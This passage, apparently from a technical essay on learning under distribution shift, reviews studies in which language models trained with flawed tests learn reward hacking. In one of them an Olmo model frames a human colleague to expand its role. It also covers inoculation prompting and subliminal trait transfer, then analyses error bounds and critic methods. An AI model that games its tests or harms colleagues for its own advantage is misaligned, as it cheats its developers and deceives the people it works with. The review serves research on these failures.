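Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Hacking was easy to produce, but broad misalignment varied widely between models and runs. One of the worst cases, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, framed a human colleague for misconduct in 65% of trials when this would expand its own role, though its average over all the tests was 12.8%.

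Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that only a hack could pass. Misalignment rose when the model began hacking, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to hack.

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on a wide range of coding tasks and let them discover reward hacks for themselves. Both models learned to hack often, including on some unfamiliar tasks, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But both scored near zero on Anthropic's tests of broader misalignment, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both were capable of broad misalignment, since fine-tuning them on data like that of Betley and colleagues produced it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement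 learning taught the models a set of tricks rather than a general disposition. A commenter on their post mentions several earlier unpublished attempts that also failed to produce broad misalignment, so the published studies may overstate how often hacking spreads.

One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, models encouraged to hack were the least misaligned and models warned against it were the most. Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting when it trains Claude. Like the educational control, the method changes the context and leaves the wrong behaviour in place.

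Inoculation prompting does not always work. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit in Llama, but they note that Golechha and colleagues measured none. In fine-tuning experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar to the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

### Why pretraining decides

Pretraining on human writing teaches a language model to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes insecure answers more likely, which lowers the training loss. The model then also adopts the character's other behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of these persona features and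 found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the scores probably only strengthened malicious behaviour that the model had already learned in pretraining.

Jose and Stastny tested the influence of earlier training by changing what Llama read before it learned to hack. When the documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, the model adopted those views after it learned to hack. When the documents described hacking as acceptable, the model approved of hacking if asked, but later became more misaligned than without them. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without reading the documents. Jose and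 Stastny conclude that such documents can add a new association but do not easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and malice.

Two students can therefore have the same architecture, training data and training error but behave differently on T because they were previously trained on different text. The bound depends on the class H of possible models, but not on where in that class training starts.

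How the fine-tuning is done seems to matter less, apart from its length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) tried different learning schedules and found none that led to a meaningfully different solution. Misalignment usually rose as the training loss fell. This fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models learn the coding task first and become misaligned later. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the progress on the task.

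Li, Dai and colleagues dispute the character explanation. They found that training Olmo on medical advice and training it on insecure code produced misalignment through nearly unrelated internal changes. Rewriting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by about half. But their own predictor is a distance measured inside the model before fine-tuning, so their account also gives pretraining a central role.

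### Traits in lists of numbers

A teacher can change a student's behaviour even when none of its labels is wrong. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a teacher model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
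3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats more often than before. Any list of numbers is an acceptable answer to the request, so someone checking the labels for mistakes would find none.

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive a version of it, and the core takes only a few lines. Suppose the teacher's training changed its weights by a small amount Δ. For some input x, let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each weight. The teacher's outputs on x then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by η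 JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this change with the teacher's is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

To a first approximation, the student never moves away from the teacher's change, because that would require a negative inner product and a square cannot be negative. If the teacher's change was a gradient step towards liking cats, the student's step also moves the student towards liking cats, or has no effect on that preference when JΔ is zero.

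Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's change was Δ = (0.3, 0.4). If J is (2, −1) on some list of numbers, then JΔ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With η = 0.1, the student's weights change by (0.04, −0.02). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the inner product of the two changes is 0.012 − 0.008 = 0.004, which is positive.

The argument holds for any input x, so the student can train on inputs that have nothing to do with the trait. In one experiment, a teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student trained on random noise, copying only some additional outputs that the teacher's training had ignored. It still recognised digits much better than chance, and noise worked better than real images. This transfer occurred even though the divergence between noise and digits is close to its maximum.

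The result depends on the starting weights. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for many reasons besides Δ, and the square no longer appears. But changing the student's starting weights doesn't change Q, T, the labels or H, so d and λ don't change either. If both students fit the numbers equally well, the bound gives them the same limit.

A shared start is not strictly necessary in practice. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, passed animal preferences between small Pythia language models and counted the runs in which the student's preference exceeded that of every control student:

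| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

The effect can also be fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the training system prompt, but in only 12.9% without one (the untrained rate was 8.9%). They found no transfer when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia, so this limit may apply only to some models or training settings.

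### Honest supervisors with scattered errors

The main objection to applying these results to ordinary supervision is that most of the data were deliberately wrong. Every answer in the original coding data was insecure, and Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write bad advice. An honest supervisor gets most labels right and doesn't intend harm.

A supervisor who errs on 10% of cases is somewhat reassuring, because Wang and colleagues found misalignment under ordinary prompts only at higher error rates. If the errors are also scattered at random, a model cannot easily learn to behave differently on them, because nothing in the input marks them. But systematic errors, such as always missing the same kind of bug, give the model a recognisable group of wrong examples, much as the insecure code was recognisable among the chat examples.

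The apparent reason for an error matters too. The educational control suggests that training on insecure code does little harm when the context gives an innocent explanation. An honest mistake usually has such an explanation, but the student is trained only on the label. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtly wrong advice, which looks more like an honest mistake, caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

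Errors also differ in influence. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one selection of 5% of the harmful examples led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, and another of the same size led to only 20%. An error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk without some idea of what the errors are.

Direct evidence about honest errors is scarce. The students in the GPT-4 experiments learned from a weak model's genuine mistakes but were tested only on the same tasks. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless data written by people and saw mild misalignment after 5 to 10 steps, but the model had also become slightly incoherent, which makes the result hard to interpret.

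The findings probably apply best to reinforcement learning, which can make a supervisor's rare errors common, as it does with a reward model's. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run whose developers checked the tasks beforehand but still merged 305 fixes across 114 task collections. One public collection revealed the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the file history. A model can exploit such flaws without anyone having planted them. The hackers in Jose and Stastny's experiments ended up hacking nearly every time, so the share of wrong examples in training can be much higher than the supervisor's error rate on ordinary work. However, Yudelson and Ivanov's models show that frequent hacking doesn't necessarily spread to other behaviour.

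Subliminal learning is a smaller concern with human supervisors, who share no weights with the student. It matters more when one version of a model writes or grades the training data for another. Grading alone may be enough to transfer a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores passed a trait to the student in some settings, but could not establish any transfer in many others.

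## Do the bounds give usable numbers for large networks?

For insecure code, the bound on the student's error was 1, the maximum possible, so it rules out nothing. Bounds for large networks are similarly high under mild shifts, including shifts the networks handle well, so the large difference between coding requests and general questions need not be the reason.

Suppose a network distinguishes source inputs from target inputs with an average error of 2%. The estimated divergence is 2(1 − 0.04) = 1.92, and Theorem 2 adds half of it to the bound, so it allows a target error of 96% even if the model makes no source errors and λ is zero. The calculation is the same whether the model transfers well or badly. A serial number in the corner of each scan does not affect the bound if no model in the class can read it, but a large network can. For a model with a source error of 5% and a λ of 3%, the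 bound falls below 50% only if the best domain classifier misclassifies more than 29% of inputs.

### Values for real networks

Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) reviewed 25 bounds on target error in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* and found that none had been computed in full in its original paper. Only three have no terms that require target labels, and those three assume covariate shift and a source that covers every possible target input.

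Breitholtz and Johansson then evaluated four bounds on two tasks built to satisfy both assumptions. One task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mixture of plain and coloured images. The other was to recognise chest X-rays with no finding, using two hospital collections mixed in different proportions. In both tasks, no input was more than about 11 times as common in the target as in the source. They also treated these density ratios as known exactly, which they never are in practice. Even so, all four bounds exceeded 1 at first.

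The main cause was the price of learning from a finite sample. The bounds were of a type called PAC-Bayes, which limits the average error of networks drawn at random around the trained weights. The price depends on how far training moved the weights from a distribution chosen beforehand, the prior. In the version with importance weights,

average target error ≤ (1/γ) · (weighted source error) + β · [KL + ln(1/δ)] / [2γ(1 − γ)m]

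Here β is the largest density ratio, m the number of labelled examples, KL the divergence between the trained distribution and the prior, δ the allowed chance of failure, and γ a free number between 0 and 1. With made-up values of β = 11, m = 50,000, γ = ½, δ = 0.05 and a weighted source error of 5%, the bound is 4.5 if KL is 10,000 and 0.32 if KL is 500. The shift makes the sampling term 11 times as large, so even a mild shift can remove a network's otherwise reasonable guarantee.

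To reduce KL, Breitholtz and Johansson trained the network briefly on part of the data, centred the prior on the result, and evaluated the bound on the remaining data. Some of the bounds then fell below 1. The tightest contained a term that requires target labels, but the importance-weighted bound was almost as tight and did not need them. Neither was precise enough to choose when to stop training, because the lowest bound and the lowest target error occurred at different times. The success also depends on the source covering the target, and they point out that in high dimensions this coverage disappears even between two Gaussians with slightly different means.

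A bound that is useless as a limit could still rank shifts by how harmful they are. Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, tested this on more than 12,000 models. They compared the estimated divergence with the actual difference between source and target error, for the usual divergence d and for a variant that considers only disagreements with the model in question. These are the rank correlations:

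| Data | Usual divergence | Model-specific divergence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Discourse relations in text | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Photographs and drawings of objects | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Amazon reviews | −0.05 | 0.41 |

The divergence is somewhat informative, but how much varies a good deal between kinds of data. In this larger study, the usual divergence had no value on Amazon reviews, although Ben-David and colleagues had found it a good guide to the best source there.

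Sicilia and colleagues also estimated the joint error using target labels and found it close to zero in most cases. These low estimates are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were measured on the same examples used to train the joint model, and a large network can fit almost any labels it trains on. The upper limits from held-out examples varied much more, and many were large.

### Replacing the worst case with a critic

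The divergence d considers every pair of models in the class, although we usually want to know about one model. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, start from that model, h. The disagreement discrepancy between h and another model c is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source:

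Δ(h,c) = ε_T(h,c) − ε_S(h,c)

If the correct labelling f is the same on both domains, then ε_T(h) = ε_S(h) + Δ(h,f) by definition. Nobody knows Δ(h,f) without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg look for a model, the critic, whose discrepancy is probably larger:

1. Freeze the network, and use either its last-layer features or its logits (the scores it gives to each class) as inputs to the critic.
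2. Train a linear critic to agree with the network's answers on source inputs and to disagree with them on unlabelled target inputs.
3. Repeat this with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data.
4. Add that discrepancy to the network's source error, along with a term for sampling error.

With n_S source and n_T target examples, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

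ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + Δ(h,c) + √( (n_S + 4n_T) · ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

Here ε_S and Δ are measured on the samples. Suppose the network errs on 5% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. With 5,000 examples from each domain and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.05 + 0.28 + 0.05, or 38%. The last term grows as the samples get smaller. With 68 target examples, as in some of the datasets Rosenfeld and Garg used, it is at least 18 percentage points.

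The bound depends on the assumption that Δ(h,f) ≤ Δ(h,c), which Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. They argue that the assumption is plausible because the critic is chosen to disagree with the network on the target, while the correct labels are not. If no simple critic that fits the source disagrees much with the network on the target, the correct labels probably don't either.

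This method can fail, as in the example of interleaved points on a line. The model that answers 0 everywhere is wrong on every target point, so Δ(h,f) is 1. But with 1,000 points per domain, no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.001. If we ignore sampling error, the method would guarantee that this model's error is at most 0.1%, when it is actually 100%.

On real images, such failures were rare. Rosenfeld and Garg tested 11 collections of datasets and compared their bound with methods that predict accuracy from the network's confidence. These are the results for networks whose training did not try to match source and target features:

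| Method | Average distance from true accuracy (points) | Cases where it did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 26% |
| Critic using features | 28.1 | 100% |
| Critic using logits | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic using logits, no sampling term | 8.3 | 76% |

The confidence methods came closer on average, but they usually overstated accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was low. The critic is the better choice when overconfidence is dangerous. For networks trained by DANN and a similar method, only 75% of the bounds from logits held. Both training methods make source and target features hard to tell apart, which also prevents a critic from treating the two differently.

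Later work found problems in training the critic where source and target inputs overlap, because it has to agree with the network on source inputs and disagree with it on similar target inputs. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) therefore gives less weight to target inputs that look like source inputs. This reduced the average distance from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of valid bounds fell from 99% to 93%, when it should have been at least 99% with δ = 0.01.

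Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, prove that with more than two classes the original training loss can miss the largest discrepancy even with unlimited data. The bound then looks tighter than it should. They replace the loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the critic gives to the network's answer. The new loss found a larger discrepancy than the original in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. When δ was small, though, bounds from both losses failed more often than the guarantee allows.

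They also tested target images altered to make the true error exceed the bound, and concluded that the assumption behind the bound may not always hold. This matters for reward models because optimising a chatbot against one in effect chooses a target on which the reward model does badly, so we can no longer argue that nobody is working against the network.

### A critic for a student and its supervisor

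The same method can be adapted to a student, at least on paper. To limit amplification, let the critic c stand in for the supervisor instead of the correct labels. If the supervisor's discrepancy with the student is no larger than the critic's, then

ε_T(s) − ε_T(w) ≤ ε_T(s,w) ≤ ε_Q(s,w) + Δ(s,c)

where Δ now compares T with Q. This needs no correct labels, and no supervisor's labels from T. Suppose the model disagrees with the radiologist on 6% of the new scanner's images, and the critic disagrees with the model on 1% of those images and 15% of the third hospital's. The model's error at the third hospital then exceeds the radiologist's by at most 20 percentage points, compared with 26 in the earlier calculation with d. The assumption would fail if the radiologist relied on something that the model's features leave out.

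Limiting the student's error itself takes a critic that agrees with the supervisor on Q and disagrees with the student on T. Marchant and colleagues' general definition allows two different reference models in this way. If the correct labelling gives no larger a difference than this critic does,

ε_T(s) ≤ ε_Q(w) + [ε_T(s,c) − ε_Q(w,c)]

The supervisor's error on Q remains in the bound, and measuring it requires a sample of correct labels. Mishra and Liu's version for domains with different labelling rules has an equivalent problem, because it adds λ back to the bound. All three papers tested networks trained on the datasets' own labels, so nobody knows how often these assumptions hold for a fallible supervisor.

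### Measures that depend on direction

The divergence from source to target equals the divergence from target to source, but transfer can be much easier one way than the other. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure this with a transfer exponent, the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies

ε_T(h)^ρ ≤ C · ε_S(h) for every h in H

Both errors are measured as the excess over the error of the best model in H. With C = 1, a source error of 1% limits the target error to 1% if ρ = 1, to 10% if ρ = 2 and to 32% if ρ = 4. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning (2020)* interprets the exponent to mean that n source labels are worth about n^(1/ρ) target labels, so 10,000 source labels are worth about 100 target labels when ρ = 2.

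In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and target inputs from 0 to 1, the correct label changes at ½, and the models are thresholds. A threshold's target error is at most twice its source error, so ρ is 1 and more source data can make the target error as small as we like. But d is also 1, so for a threshold with a source error of 1%, Theorem 2 only guarantees a target error of at most 51%, although the target error is in fact at most 2%.

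When one domain has few inputs near the boundary, how well a classifier transfers depends on which domain is the source. Suppose the correct label changes at 0, source inputs lie between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that they become rarer towards 0, and target inputs are spread evenly over the same range. A classifier with its threshold at 0.1 then mislabels 1% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. If the domains are swapped, a classifier with 1% error on the evenly spread inputs has 0.01% error on the others. If graders label mainly clear-cut answers, a student can do very well on those and still place the boundary badly for borderline answers. Labels on borderline answers transfer much better to clear-cut ones.

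Density ratios also depend on which distribution is the source and which is the target, but they don't depend on which models are in the class. If every target image is a brighter copy of a source image, the source may contain none of the target images, and the largest ratio is then infinite. But a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin gives an image and its brighter copy the same label, so ρ is 1 for the class of such classifiers.

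None of this gives a number for a large network, because finding ρ requires knowing the target errors of all the models in H. Hanneke and Kpotufe show that a learner with some target labels can do nearly as well as possible without knowing ρ, by choosing the model with the lowest target error among those with low source error. Their main results assume that the best model for the source is also best for the target. A supervisor with systematic errors violates this assumption, so the bound must also include the excess target error of the model that best fits the supervisor's labels.

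### Refusing an unfamiliar sample

In testable learning with distribution shift, the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either outputs a model or rejects the target sample. Any model it outputs must have low target error with high probability. It must also accept a target sample that comes from the source distribution, so it can't always reject.

One simple test compares all the models that fit the source labels and fails if they disagree on many target inputs. The keyword rules for film reviews would fail, because models that fit every labelled review can disagree on all the others. The interleaved points would pass, because the thresholds that fit the source disagree on at most one target point, even though all of them get almost every target point wrong. The guarantee therefore requires a small λ, as the ordinary bound does.

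Checking every model that fits the source data is impossible for a large network, but one can search for a model, called a critic, that disagrees with the deployed one. Marchant and colleagues tested such a detector on heart disease records with five levels of severity. It flags a shift when a critic can disagree with the deployed model more often on target data than on source data. With only 10 target records, it separated shifted from unshifted samples with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.82 using the earlier training loss. With 50 records, both AUCs were close to 1. The detector can flag a suspicious sample, but it doesn't bound the error.

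### Accuracy and agreement on a line

Another approach relies on regularities across models and offers no guarantees. Accuracy-on-the-line is the observation that many models' source and target accuracies, plotted against each other, often lie close to a line. A few models' accuracies on labelled target data are then enough to predict the rest from their source accuracies. Agreement-on-the-line is the observation that the rates at which pairs of models agree on source and target inputs often follow nearly the same line, so the line can be estimated without target labels. Suppose pairs that agree on 90% of source inputs agree on 75% of target inputs, and pairs that agree on 80% of source inputs agree on 60% of target inputs. The line through these points predicts a target accuracy of about 67.5% for a model with a source accuracy of 85%.

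Rosenfeld and Garg object that anyone using such a method implicitly assumes the pattern will hold for the next shift, and gets no warning if it doesn't. Source accuracy was a poor guide to target accuracy for census data under strong conditional shift, for Jeon and colleagues' AlexNets on new cameras in 2025, and for reward models trained on weak labels in 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' shifted intervals, target accuracy falls linearly as source accuracy rises, so the best model on the source is the worst on the target.

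Agreement is a particularly poor guide to accuracy when the students share a supervisor. If they all learn the same systematic errors, they agree where they are wrong. Perfect copies of the supervisor agree on every input in both domains, so the line predicts no loss of accuracy, however much accuracy the supervisor loses.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining makes it unclear what counts as the source distribution. A language model's features come from a vast collection of text that outsiders cannot sample, and pretraining may already have covered a dataset that is absent from the fine-tuning data. The trust functions may have had the same problem on a smaller scale, if their training data included some of the supposedly new questions.

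One could instead treat pretraining data as many domains and ask how many a learner has to see. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, bound this number without measuring any distance between domains, provided that one model in the class does reasonably well on all of them. Their general upper bound grows with the VC dimension of the class. According to Breitholtz and Johansson, the VC dimension of common networks grows at least as fast as the number of parameters times the number of layers. For a model with billions of parameters, the bound is therefore billions of domains, although the number needed could be far smaller.

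A pretrained student may also be able to do much of the task before it is trained on any labels, as the 13-billion-parameter student in the trust-function experiments could. When this ability leads the student to disagree with wrong labels, its actual error falls but the chained bound rises.

Fine-tuning reaches only a small part of the class H, which could make the bounds tighter. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic from features to logits, the average distance between their bound and the true accuracy fell from 28 to 15 points. But with too few dimensions, the critic could no longer find the larger discrepancies, and the bounds became invalid. In a PAC-Bayes bound, if the prior is centred on the pretrained weights, a student that moves only a little from them has a small KL. The prior must be independent of the data used to evaluate the bound, and it isn't if the pretraining text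 contains the test questions. The 2026 experiments on subliminal learning found that where training starts also affects behaviour on unrelated inputs, and neither d nor λ reflects this.

Finally, the bounds concern the share of inputs a model labels wrongly, but people use language models to write answers and carry out tasks. Mishra and Liu leave defining disagreement for such outputs to future work. One can ask a yes/no question about each answer, such as whether it is malicious, but the resulting error rate depends on the prompts and counts a trivial fault the same as a disastrous one. For the GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code, a valid bound on misaligned answers to ordinary prompts would not have revealed the misalignment in their answers to prompts that asked for a Python string.
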